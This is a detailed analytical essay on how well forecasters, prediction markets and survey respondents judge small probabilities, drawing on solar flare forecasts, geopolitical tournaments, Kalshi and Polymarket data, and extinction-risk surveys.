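The most direct evidence on forecasts of 1, 2 and 5 percent comes from space weather. The US Space Weather Prediction Center issues a daily probability of an X-class solar flare, the most intense kind, which can disrupt radio and endanger astronauts. Its next-day forecasts take the values 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, then rise in steps of five percentage points, with a couple of gaps, to 75 percent. The forecasters start from a base rate, the past flaring rate of sunspot groups of the same type, and adjust it by judgment.

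Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, checked 9,828 days of these forecasts. X-class flares occurred on 254 of the days, or 2.6 percent. Their counts allow a comparison between days on which the forecast was 1 or 2 percent and days on which it was 5 percent or more:

| Days | Forecast | Number of days | Days with a flare | Frequency |
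|---|---|---|---|---|
| After more than 30 days without a flare | 1 or 2% | 5,745 | 10 | 0.17% |
| After more than 30 days without a flare | 5% or more | 1,313 | 56 | 4.3% |
| One to three days after a flare | 1 or 2% | 39 | 1 | 2.6% |
| One to three days after a flare | 5% or more | 726 | 150 | 21% |
| All days (estimated from rounded rates) | 1 or 2% | about 6,500 | about 18 | 0.3% |
| All days (estimated from rounded rates) | 5% or more | about 3,300 | about 236 | 7% |

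After a quiet month, flares were about 25 times as frequent on days with the higher forecasts as on days with the lower ones. This is strong evidence of discrimination, and correlation between outcomes does little to weaken it. A flare counts in the first two rows only if more than 30 quiet days came before it, so any two of the 66 flares are at least a month apart. The smaller group in the third row provides much less evidence. Its one flare in 39 days is compatible with a true rate as low as 0.1 percent or as high as 13 percent.

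Calibration was much worse. If all 5,745 low forecasts had been exactly 1 percent, they would have implied about 57 flares. There were ten, so the low forecasts were at least five times too high. One cause was the scale, because a forecaster who believed the chance was 0.2 percent could not go below 1. The higher forecasts were also too high. If they had all been exactly 5 percent, they would have implied 66 flares, but 56 happened. Some of these forecasts were above 5 percent, so the excess was larger than that, but it can't be calculated from the counts alone.

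The counts group forecasts of 1 percent with those of 2 percent, and forecasts of 5 percent with everything higher, so they cannot show whether a 1 differed from a 2, or how much of the contrast comes from days with forecasts of 20 or 30 percent. Some of the sorting must also have been easy, because flares follow the Sun's eleven-year cycle and anyone who knows the date can say that they are rarer near the minimum. But the forecasters did add something. On a standard measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.87 for all days. The best simple alternative, an average of three methods that use little more than recent flares and the sunspot number, scored 0.80.

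Camporeale and Berger themselves judge the official forecasts far more harshly, as no better than rules that take no effort to apply. They base most of this verdict on turning the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. With the cutoff at 50 percent, the forecasters "miss" 92 percent of X-class flares, but a calibrated forecaster seldom has reason to go above 50 percent for something that happens on one day in forty. When they lower the cutoff to 5 percent, they object that 95 percent of the warnings after a quiet month were false alarms, but an event correctly given a 5 percent chance fails to happen 95 times in 100. They also argue that the best cutoff should be near 50 percent, and that finding it at 5 percent is a sign of bad calibration. By the measure they use, however, the best cutoff for a calibrated forecaster is the base rate, here 2.6 percent, and 5 percent is the first available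 step above it.

Their complaint about calibration has more substance, since the reliability diagrams put the X-class forecasts too high, above all beyond 20 percent. (They disclose that ChatGPT produced about 80 percent of the first draft and much of the code. The data and code are public, so others can check the counts.)

### Forecasters who were certain

Forecasters do not get thousands of questions about politics, and they cannot look up how often a given type of government has fallen as they can look up the record for a type of sunspot. The best evidence is from the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's tournament. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses the project's first three years, with 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. It leaves out the superforecasters of the second and third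 years, so the forecasts are mostly from ordinary volunteers.

For each forecast, the analysis took the outcome that the forecaster thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes happened. No question had more than five possible answers, so these probabilities were never below 20 percent. On yes-or-no questions, though, forecasts near 100 percent also show how well forecasters judge small probabilities, because giving one answer a 99 percent chance means giving the other 1 percent.

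On average the forecasters were 65.4 percent confident and 63.3 percent correct, which makes them overconfident by about two percentage points (the abstract gives three). Moore and colleagues rightly call this small compared with the nine points found in a review of earlier research. Confidence was close to accuracy over most of the scale, but not at the top. Forecasts made with 95 percent confidence came true 90 percent of the time, and those made with complete certainty, which were 7.8 percent of the total, came true 84 percent of the time.

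Equivalently, outcomes that these forecasters put at 5 percent happened 10 percent of the time, and outcomes that they called impossible happened 16 percent of the time. The error was larger for the outcomes called impossible, and these also happened more often than the ones put at 5 percent, so a reader who took a forecast of zero as a stronger assurance than one of 5 percent would have been misled.

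The strength of this result depends on the number of questions, which is at most 344 in either group. If every question had contributed equally to both groups, the margin of error would be about four points on the 84 percent figure and three on the 90 percent figure. Those margins are easily small enough to show that certainty was not justified, but only just small enough to show that forecasts made with certainty did worse than 95 percent forecasts. The real margins must be wider, because some questions attracted many more of these forecasts than others. A few upsets that surprised hundreds of people at once could explain why the forecasts made with certainty did worse.

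The worst extreme forecasts were made early, often months before a question's deadline. Moore and colleagues compare the people who made them to baseball players swinging for a home run. The Brier score rewards honesty on average, but the project published leaderboards, and someone who mainly wants to finish first may find a gamble worthwhile. Extreme forecasts made near the deadline were more often right, as one would expect if many of them simply reflected how little time was left. A 99 percent forecast that a president will still be in office on Friday takes less skill when made on Wednesday than when made in January.

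An hour of training in probability, which included a warning about overconfidence, led to a lasting improvement in average calibration. Untrained people who worked alone were overconfident by 4.3 points on average, and trained people in teams by 0.7. But forecasts near 100 percent were less accurate whether or not people were trained, and whether they worked alone or in teams. Forecasters in their third year were also no better calibrated than those in their first. Good average calibration is therefore a weak reason to trust a forecaster's most extreme probabilities, and so is the use of methods known to improve it.

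### What superforecasters lose when their numbers are rounded

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether fine detail in forecasts was useful by removing it. They used 888,328 forecasts from all four years of the tournament, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They divided the probability scale into bands, moved each forecast to the middle of its band, and recalculated the Brier score. If the score got worse, the removed detail must have carried information. They averaged the scores within each question, so their sample consisted of 380 questions rather than 888,328 forecasts.

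With seven equal bands, the lowest runs from 0 to 14 percent, and rounding changes every forecast in it to about 7 percent. The table shows how much rounding increases the Brier score. A minus sign means that rounding improved the forecasts. Each row also covers the matching band at the top of the scale.

| Original forecast | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
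|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 15–28% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 29–42% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Superforecasters were therefore the only group for whom precision helped most near zero and one. For forecasters as a whole, replacing every forecast under 14 percent with 7 percent made little difference, and it slightly improved scores on the median question. Under the logarithmic score, the same change improved scores by 7.5 percent at the median but made superforecasters' scores 55 percent worse. To avoid infinite penalties in that calculation, Friedman and colleagues changed forecasts of 0 percent to 1 percent, so the result cannot distinguish between the two. These findings fit what Moore and colleagues found about ordinary volunteers, but they are hardly independent confirmation, since most of the questions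 and many of the people are the same.

Friedman and colleagues wanted to know whether intelligence analysts should use numbers instead of phrases such as "unlikely", so they stress that their overall result does not depend on extreme estimates. The table supports them, because forecasters as a whole gained more from precision between 15 and 28 percent than below 14 percent. The result also does not depend on "lay-ups", their term for forecasts of 5 percent or less, or 95 percent or more, in the last two weeks before a question closed. Lay-ups made up one forecast in eight. But because the overall result does not depend on extreme estimates, it is not evidence that precision helps for probabilities near zero or one. Only the superforecasters' row for 0–14 percent bears on that question.

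The 85.8 percent in that row is less impressive than it looks, because it is a proportion of a very small score. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 percent, and rounding moves a correct forecast up to 7 percent. The expected Brier score rises by about 0.004, or 38 percent of its original value. Moving a correct forecast of 44 percent up to 50 percent also raises the score by about 0.004, but this is only 1.5 percent of its original value. The same increase in points is always a much larger percentage of the score when the forecast is near zero.

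The same example shows that rounding can cause a large loss even when a forecaster hasn't discriminated between questions. Suppose she says 1 percent for every question in the lowest band and is right about the overall rate. Rounding her forecasts to 7 percent, the band's midpoint, still makes her score 38 percent worse, because 7 percent is too high for the group. Friedman and colleagues report that their findings hold when they round to the average forecast in a band instead of its midpoint, which should reduce this problem. However, that check covers their findings in general, not the lowest band in particular.

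They also tried a second set of bands, which is more informative about 1 and 5 percent. The US Director of National Intelligence recommends seven phrases that cover ranges of unequal width, and the lowest, "remote", stops at 5 percent. Rounding to these ranges turns all of the superforecasters' forecasts from 0 to 5 percent into roughly 3 percent. Their average loss of accuracy over the whole scale was 6.1 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for the seven equal bands, and the median loss was 1.7 percent compared with 10.2. Most of the loss from the equal bands therefore came from rounding forecasts under 5 percent to 7 percent. The differences among forecasts from 0 to 5 percent can account for only a small part of the superforecasters' accuracy.

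Superforecasters would lose little from rounding whether they had Ben's ability to tell 1 percent from 5 or none at all, so their small loss doesn't show that they lack it. Ben sorts perfectly, but rounding both of his numbers to 3 percent, which would make his forecasts the same as Anna's, would worsen his Brier score by only 1.4 percent.

These data are unlikely to settle the matter because they include too few questions. Even Ben would need about 560 questions at 1 and 5 percent, and there were only 380 over the whole scale. Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal categories each person could divide the scale into before further detail stopped making a detectable difference. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 categories, each about nine percentage points wide, so 1 and 5 percent fall into the same one. Their test is deliberately conservative, and people who answered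 more questions tended to get higher results, partly because a longer record makes small losses in accuracy easier to detect. The 11.3 figure is therefore better read as the precision that can be shown from an individual's record, and superforecasters may be capable of more.

### Professional analysts and longer horizons

Most of the people in the tournament were volunteers, but there is some evidence that professionals can be calibrated too. Friedman and colleagues cite Mandel and Barnes (2014), who found the forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports surprisingly well calibrated. That finding covers the probability scale as a whole, so it does not establish that an analyst's 1 percent forecasts are right. The tournament volunteers had an average error of only two points, but their error at the very top of the scale was sixteen.

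The tournament also tested only short-range forecasts. In its first three years, questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, and the forecasts in Friedman and colleagues' data were made an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot show how well people would use precise probabilities in forecasts several years ahead. A study Philip Tetlock published in 2005 gives some reason for concern. According to Moore and colleagues, his political experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 when they made long-term forecasts in their own fields. People making short-term forecasts outside their fields were overconfident by about three points.

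Those figures are averages over all levels of confidence, so they do not give an error rate for forecasts of 1 percent. But they suggest that a good record on questions lasting a few months is a poor guide to forecasts for the next decade. A record on longer questions takes much more time to build. Even the smallest useful test of a forecaster's 1 percent forecasts needs 59 separate questions. If each concerns an event within ten years, she has to make all 59 forecasts at the start and wait ten years to learn whether she has passed.

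## Overprediction of rare events and its causes

The volunteers in IARPA's tournament made their most extreme forecasts too extreme, while the solar forecasters' lowest forecasts were several times too high. Betting markets provide much larger samples than either group, and in most of them cheap contracts pay out less often than their prices imply. This favourite–longshot bias, which researchers have reported at racetracks since the 1940s, is the best-documented case of overprediction. But prices result from trades, so they can be too high even if nobody overestimates the chance of the event.

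### What cheap contracts pay

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, analysed Kalshi prices from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. For each of 46,282 contracts, they took the last price before the market closed and, where available, prices at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. Someone who buys "yes" at 5 cents trades with someone who buys "no" at 95, so each trade gives two prices. This gave 313,972 prices, a third of them between 1 and 10 cents. Contracts in this range lost more than 60 percent on average after fees, while those above 50 cents made a small profit.

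Small pricing errors can cause losses this large. Bürgi and colleagues point out that a 5-cent contract that wins 3 percent of the time is overpriced by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40 percent of their money on average.

Becker (2026), in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, found a much milder bias in 72.1 million Kalshi trades. Contracts at 5 cents won 4.18 percent of the time, so their buyers lost 16 percent before fees. Buyers of "Yes" contracts at 1 cent lost 41 percent, which implies that those contracts won about 0.6 percent of the time. Part of the difference probably comes from sampling. Bürgi and colleagues give a contract's closing price as much weight as any earlier one, and by closing time many outcomes are practically settled. A contract with a 0.1 percent chance cannot trade below Kalshi's minimum of 1 cent, and at that price its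 buyer loses 90 percent on average. Consistent with this, Bürgi and colleagues find larger losses on cheap contracts on the last day.

For Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, followed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase under 10 cents would have earned if the buyer had kept the contract to the end, leaving out fees. The answer depends on how they average:

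| What counts equally | Average return | 95 percent interval | Payout rate minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
| Every dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
| Every event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as those for each candidate in the 2024 presidential election. Cheap contracts had worse returns in events with many contracts. Those events dominate an average over contracts but not an average over events, which explains nearly all of the change from a 6.3 percent loss to a 4.1 percent gain. The interval for the dollar-weighted return is very wide despite the hundreds of millions of trades, because a few heavily traded events can determine the result.

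The first row looks contradictory because buyers lost money on contracts that paid out slightly more often than their prices implied. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and wins 0.5 percent of the time, and another costs 9 cents and wins 10 percent of the time. On average, they win a quarter of a point more often than their prices imply. But the first loses 50 percent and the second gains 11 percent, for an average return of about −19 percent. Prices under 10 cents were slightly too low when measured in points but too high when measured in ratios, which matter more for comparing 1 percent with 5 percent. The error in ratios was largest for the cheapest contracts.

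Market prices can still be good forecasts overall when 1-cent contracts are worth only half a cent, because an error of half a percentage point hardly affects an average over the whole scale. An article in Investment Officer, a trade publication, covers research suggesting that Polymarket's prices often behave like serious probability forecasts, and discusses a study of the exchange by Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther.

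### Politics, sport and the weather

The bias varies a great deal with the subject of the bet. Le estimated the slope on the log-odds scale separately for each subject and for the time left before closing. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 percent. On average the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before closing, but subjects differ widely around that average. The last column of this table applies some of the Kalshi slopes to a price of 5 cents, assuming the other term in the equation, the intercept, is zero:

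| Subject | Time to closing | Slope | Probability implied by 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 2 days to a week | 1.83 | 0.5% |
| Sport | More than a month | 1.74 | 0.6% |
| Sport | 1 to 2 days | 1.08 | 4.0% |
| Weather | Under an hour | 0.69 | 12% |

Taken literally, these figures imply that an event priced at 5 cents is 25 times as likely in a weather market about to close as in a political market a few days from closing, but they are only approximate. Five cents is at the edge of Le's data, so the slopes depend mostly on prices nearer the middle, and the intercept is not always zero. Le also estimates that about half the variation between slopes is noise after accounting for the relationship between trades on the same event, though the contrast between politics and weather remains after that adjustment.

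Bürgi and colleagues, using data from the same exchange, did not find that politics stood out. They regressed the profit on a "yes" contract on its price, so a positive coefficient means cheap contracts do worse than expensive ones. The coefficient was 0.034 for all subjects and 0.022 for politics, and the politics estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their result most likely differs from Le's because Le's slopes give large trades more influence, while Bürgi and colleagues counted each daily price once, regardless of how much money changed hands. In Kalshi's political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract.

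On Polymarket, the bias is clearest in politics and cryptocurrency. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find that political contracts under 10 cents lost 16 percent when every contract counted equally and 46 percent when every dollar counted equally. In cryptocurrency, the losses were 15 and 13 percent. Cheap sports contracts made money by both methods, though neither gain is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier studies cited in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found the reverse bias in some American betting on baseball and ice hockey.

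Cheap weather contracts on Polymarket lost 25 percent when every contract counts equally but gained 25 percent when every dollar does. In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities and followed prices as the hottest hour approached. Traders in these markets choose among 7 to 11 temperature ranges, and exactly one wins. Two days before the hottest hour, ranges priced at 10 cents or less were about 0.9 points too expensive. Three to nine hours before it, they were slightly too cheap.

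The larger error was at high prices. Six hours ahead, ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about ten points less often than their prices implied. Since one range has to win, traders were underestimating the combined chance of the others, which is overconfidence rather than overprediction. This agrees with the low slope Le found for weather markets near closing. Qiu and Qiu also tested whether anyone could profit from the overpricing of unlikely ranges by betting against each of them 30 to 48 hours ahead. Of 11,924 such bets in one month, 97.8 percent won, but the bettor would still have lost 0.13 percent before fees, so the low prices were about right in that month at least.

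A market can also be biased towards one kind of answer. On the website Manifold, users trade with play money on questions they write, including questions about themselves, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 6,150 of these personal markets with markets about outside events. Final prices in the personal markets averaged 49.4 percent, but only 45.0 percent of the answers were "yes". For outside events the gap was 0.9 points.

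Nearly all markets, whether on outside events or people's goals, opened at 50 percent, so the site's users did not start out with this bias. On the first day, other users lowered prices for outside events by 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events happen, but lowered prices for people's goals by only 0.8 points. When the question named something its author would not want, such as a relapse or an illness, they lowered the price, and Chen and colleagues found no overpricing in the 294 markets of this kind.

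The bias on goals largely disappears near zero and one. The gap was 9.4 points among personal markets with final prices between 20 and 80 percent, but 1.5 points among those below 20 or above 80, compared with 0.8 for outside events. Overprediction of goals therefore occurs mostly when the outcome is uncertain, and it gives little reason to lower a forecast of 1 percent.

### When a price is not a belief

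Suppose every trader on an exchange believes that an event has a 1 percent chance of happening within a year. A contract that pays a dollar if the event happens could still trade at 3 cents. Selling at that price is in effect buying "no" for 97 cents. If the event does not happen, the seller gets a dollar back, a profit of 3.1 percent, which might be less than a savings account would have paid.

With interest at 4 percent, a "no" contract with a 99 percent chance of paying a dollar in a year is worth 0.99/1.04, or 95.2 cents, today. A seller of the "yes" side therefore needs at least 4.8 cents. A buyer who also believes the chance of "yes" is 1 percent would pay no more than 0.96 cents. At any price between those two figures, nobody who believes 1 percent has a reason to trade and so correct the price. A price of 4 cents on a one-year contract is therefore weak evidence that traders believe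 the chance is 4 percent rather than 1 percent.

Tied-up capital can explain overpricing only in contracts that are far from closing. Over ten days, the same interest rate raises the seller's minimum price by about a tenth of a cent. Page and Clemen (2013), cited by Bürgi and colleagues, found overpriced longshots on InTrade, an earlier exchange, well before closing but no significant errors near it, as we would expect if tied-up capital were the cause. On Kalshi, however, Bürgi and colleagues find the bias at every horizon from ten days to the final trade. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe test the explanation more directly, using Polymarket events on which a trader who sells several outcomes can use the same deposit for all of them. This ties up less cash, but losses on cheap contracts were no smaller on those events.

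Fees can also make prices differ from beliefs. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* models a market whose price would equal the true probability without fees. A fee on winnings generally moves the price away from that probability, while an equal trading fee on both sides does not. But even an equal fee is a larger share of a cheap contract's price. In the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price. At a price of 3 cents, the fee is about a fifth of a cent, or 6.8 percent of what the buyer of "yes" pays and 0.2 percent of what the buyer of "no" pays.

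A fee of about 7 percent cannot produce a 60 percent loss, and only some traders paid it. Kalshi charged "takers", who accept posted offers, but not "makers", who post them. Across all prices, takers lost 31 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for makers. Makers who bought at 10 cents or less also lost money, though they paid no fee. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also find losses in Polymarket markets without reported fees.

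Another cost is the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, puts half this gap at 6.5 to 9 percent for Polymarket's least likely outcomes and attributes it to a shortage of traders willing to post offers, not to psychology. A trader who always accepts the posted price would lose about that much on contracts whose midpoint prices were right. This is close to the 6.3 percent loss on cheap Polymarket contracts, weighting every contract equally, so the gap could explain much of that loss. It cannot explain all of it, because buyers who posted their own offers also lost money.

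Even without these costs, a price need not equal traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues summarize a model by Charles Manski (2006) in which traders care only about expected profit and stake everything they have. At a price p, their average belief can lie anywhere from p² to 2p − p². A price of 5 cents could reflect an average belief between 0.25 and 9.75 percent, and a price of 1 cent one between 0.01 and 1.99 percent, so traders whose beliefs average 1 percent could produce either price.

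Later models assume that traders bet more cautiously and that their beliefs are spread symmetrically around the average, which makes the price match the average belief. Symmetry is doubtful in the tail. If the average is 1 percent, nobody can be more than one point below it, but a few people may be twenty points above.

### Misjudging a small chance and overweighting it

Some overprediction does come from what people believe. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. As a starting point, they told some participants that road accidents kill about 50,000 a year and others that electrocution kills about 1,000. People overestimated deaths from rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from common ones such as diabetes and stroke. The researchers attributed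 part of the error to memory, since people hear about tornado victims but rarely about strangers who die of diabetes.

The size of the overestimates depended partly on the experiment, since people who started from the electrocution figure gave lower estimates than those who started from road accidents. They were also estimating published frequencies. Solar forecasters start from a table of past flares, which gives them some protection against errors of memory, but there is no such table for an unprecedented event.

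A bettor can know that a chance is small and still pay too much for it. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000. Both options are worth the same on average, but 72 percent chose the gamble. When the amounts were losses, 83 percent chose to lose 5 for certain rather than risk losing 5,000. Participants had been told the probability, so they were giving it too much weight in their decisions rather than misjudging it. This explains why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

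In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to choices of this kind:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the probability the person has been told, w is the weight it gets in the decision, and γ was about 0.61 for gains. A 1 percent chance of winning then gets a weight of 5.5 percent, and a 5 percent chance gets 13 percent. The larger chance is five times as likely but worth only 2.4 times as much to the bettor. She could still correctly say 1 percent if asked for a probability instead of a bet.

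Bürgi and colleagues' model of Kalshi shows how hard it is to separate the two errors using prices. They assume that traders disagree with one another and that their average belief is

true chance + β × (50% − true chance)

so that β measures how far beliefs lean towards 50 percent. Without any leaning, their model implies that makers would earn their best returns on cheap contracts, which is the opposite of what happened. The best fits had β between 0.06 and 0.12, and the authors settle on 0.09, which they call a modest bias. It is modest in the middle of the scale, where it moves 40 percent to 41. But it turns a true chance of 1 percent into an average belief of 5.4 percent.

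That figure comes from a simple formula fitted to ten broad price bands, so it does not measure what traders believe about 1 percent events. Prices would look much the same whether traders believed the probability was 5.4 percent or believed it was 1 percent and, as Tversky and Kahneman's formula suggests, bet as if it were 5.5 percent.

*Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) tested whether a love of risk or errors about probability better explain betting prices in horse races. Both can produce the same prices for simple bets on the winner, but they should produce different prices for more complicated bets, such as which horses finish first and second. The prices of those bets fitted errors about probability better than a love of risk. But Snowberg and Wolfers count overweighting a known probability as one of those errors, so their result does not show that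 bettors would have stated the wrong probabilities if asked.

The Polymarket data are also evidence against the idea that a fixed group of gamblers causes the losses. The 10 percent of accounts with the strongest past preference for longshots made 27 percent of the next month's purchases of cheap contracts, so the preference persists. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe find that these accounts' returns were about as poor as those of other buyers of such contracts.

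### Splitting an outcome into parts

People can give the same event different probabilities depending on how the question divides up the possibilities. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked people for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58 percent. Other people gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. These three categories cover the same deaths, but the figures added up to 73 percent.

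Tversky and Koehler explain this by supposing that people judge descriptions, not events. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), and the judged probability of A as against an alternative B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of an event reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid, so the parts together receive more support than the whole. A risk analyst who asks about fire, flood and sabotage separately will usually get a higher total probability than one who asks about "an accident".

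Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose a different mechanism, in which people start by giving every listed outcome an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, people's probabilities were biased towards equal shares however the researchers divided up the possibilities. This bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

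A simple formula shows how much this could matter for rare events. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.09 to equal shares and the rest to her real belief. With n outcomes on the list, she states

0.09/n + 0.91 × belief

On a yes-or-no question n is 2, and the formula is the same as Bürgi and colleagues' formula for Kalshi traders. She then gives 5.4 percent to an event she believes has a 1 percent chance. If the event is one of ten listed outcomes, she gives it only 1.8 percent, because an equal share is now 10 percent instead of 50. Splitting an outcome into smaller ones still raises the total she gives it. On a yes-or-no question, she gives 13.6 percent to an outcome she believes has a 10 percent chance. If she divides that outcome into ten of 1 percent each and leaves the alternative whole, she gives the ten a total of 17.3 percent.

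Prediction markets provide some evidence of splitting. Bürgi and colleagues fitted separate regressions to markets with a single yes-or-no question and markets that list several outcomes, only one of which can win. They estimate that a "yes" contract priced at 5 cents pays on average about 0.4 cents less than it costs in single-question markets and 1.7 cents less in multiple-outcome markets. The uncertainty in the single-question estimate is larger than the estimate itself, and the regressions were not designed for extreme prices. On Polymarket, low-priced contracts had worse returns in events with many contracts, which is also consistent with splitting, but returns did not fall steadily as the number of contracts rose. Splitting may well contribute to the favourite–longshot bias, but the market data cannot show how much.

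### Random error

Forecasters with no psychological bias at all can appear to overpredict rare events. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 questions with a true chance of 1 percent and 100 with a true chance of 20 percent. She knows that these are the only two kinds, but she confuses them a tenth of the time, at random:

| | True chance 1% | True chance 20% | Expected events | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
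| She says 1% | 900 questions | 10 questions | 11 | 1.2% |
| She says 20% | 100 questions | 90 questions | 19 | 10% |

If an analyst sorted the questions by their true chances, those with a true chance of 1 percent would have an average forecast of 2.9 percent, so the forecaster would appear to overpredict rare events almost threefold. Those with a true chance of 20 percent would have an average forecast of 18.1 percent, so she would appear to underestimate the more likely events. Lichtenstein and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared people's estimates of causes of death with the true frequencies. Random error could therefore explain part of their result, but not why people overestimated dramatic causes more than equally rare dull ones.

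Analysts rarely know the true chances, so they have to group forecasts by the probability the forecaster gave. Her 1 percent forecasts look slightly overconfident, because those events happen 1.2 percent of the time. Her 20 percent forecasts look twice as high as they should be, because more than half of them are for questions with a true chance of 1 percent that she mistook for 20 percent ones. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* that the same judgments can look too extreme when grouped by what people said and too cautious when grouped by the true probabilities, and that random error alone can cause both.

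If she knew how often she made mistakes, she could correct for them by saying 1.2 percent instead of 1 and 10 percent instead of 20. She would then be perfectly calibrated, though no better at telling the questions apart. But the right correction also depends on the mix of questions. If 500 questions rather than 100 had a true probability of 20 percent, and she confused them at the same rate, events she put at 1 percent would happen 2.0 percent of the time and events she put at 20 percent would happen 16.5 percent of the time. Her low forecasts would then be overconfident by a factor of two.

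The mix of questions may help to explain why markets and tournaments err in opposite directions. Two-thirds of the Kalshi prices were at 10 cents or less, or 90 cents or more, so nearly hopeless contracts are very common. A contract that ends up at 8 cents by mistake is then more likely to be a hopeless one priced too high than a promising one priced too low. IARPA's organisers, by contrast, chose questions whose answers looked uncertain. When a volunteer wrongly called an outcome impossible, it often had a real chance of happening. (Random error has a further effect on averages of several people's forecasts, which some analysts correct by pushing the average outward.)

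The bias on Kalshi persists even in heavily traded contracts, where it should mostly disappear if noise is its main cause. Bürgi and colleagues divided the contracts into five groups by the amount of money traded. The coefficient that measures the bias was largest in the least-traded group, at 0.045, but it was still 0.032 in the most-traded group, where trading averaged about $280,000 per contract.

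Noise explains even less of the solar forecasters' overprediction. The lowest step on their scale was 1 percent, so any day they put there by mistake really had a higher chance of a flare than that. Such mistakes would have made flares more frequent than the forecasts implied, but flares were much rarer.

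## How the response scale changes small probabilities

The solar forecasters' lowest forecasts were too high partly because their scale had no step below 1 percent. The form of the question has made a far larger difference in surveys about human extinction. One example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament asked experts and superforecasters for the chances of disasters from nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI. The Institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the Institute, says these graduates were largely from the UK and the US.

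### One sample, two kinds of answer

The graduates first answered in percentages. Their median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and those of its experts.

In a follow-up survey, the Institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to fill in X so that each risk had a "1-in-X" chance of happening. The medians were now tiny:

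| Risk by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimate for extinction from any cause moved by 13.6 on the log-odds scale, about eight times the distance between 1 and 5 percent. The estimate for extinction from AI moved by a similar amount, so the ratio between the two hardly changed. The median for AI was 40 percent of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50 percent when they answered in odds. As a group, they seem to have had a fairly steady idea of AI's share of the danger but almost no idea how large the total danger was.

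The lower figures aren't necessarily more carefully considered. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal for explaining small chances to the public, lists the yearly chance of a supernova close enough to Earth to have significant biological effects. Its figure works out at about 1 in 630 million, or 1 in 8 million over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100. The median respondent gave extinction from all causes about half that chance. The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, since such a supernova might not kill everyone, but they suggest that few respondents calculated their answers.

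### Examples, habits and whole numbers

The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its survey can't show which change lowered the estimates. People may have taken the examples as a hint about how large an answer was expected, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The medians of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are close to the 1 in 10 million given for the future president, as they would be if people started from that example and judged extinction somewhat less likely.

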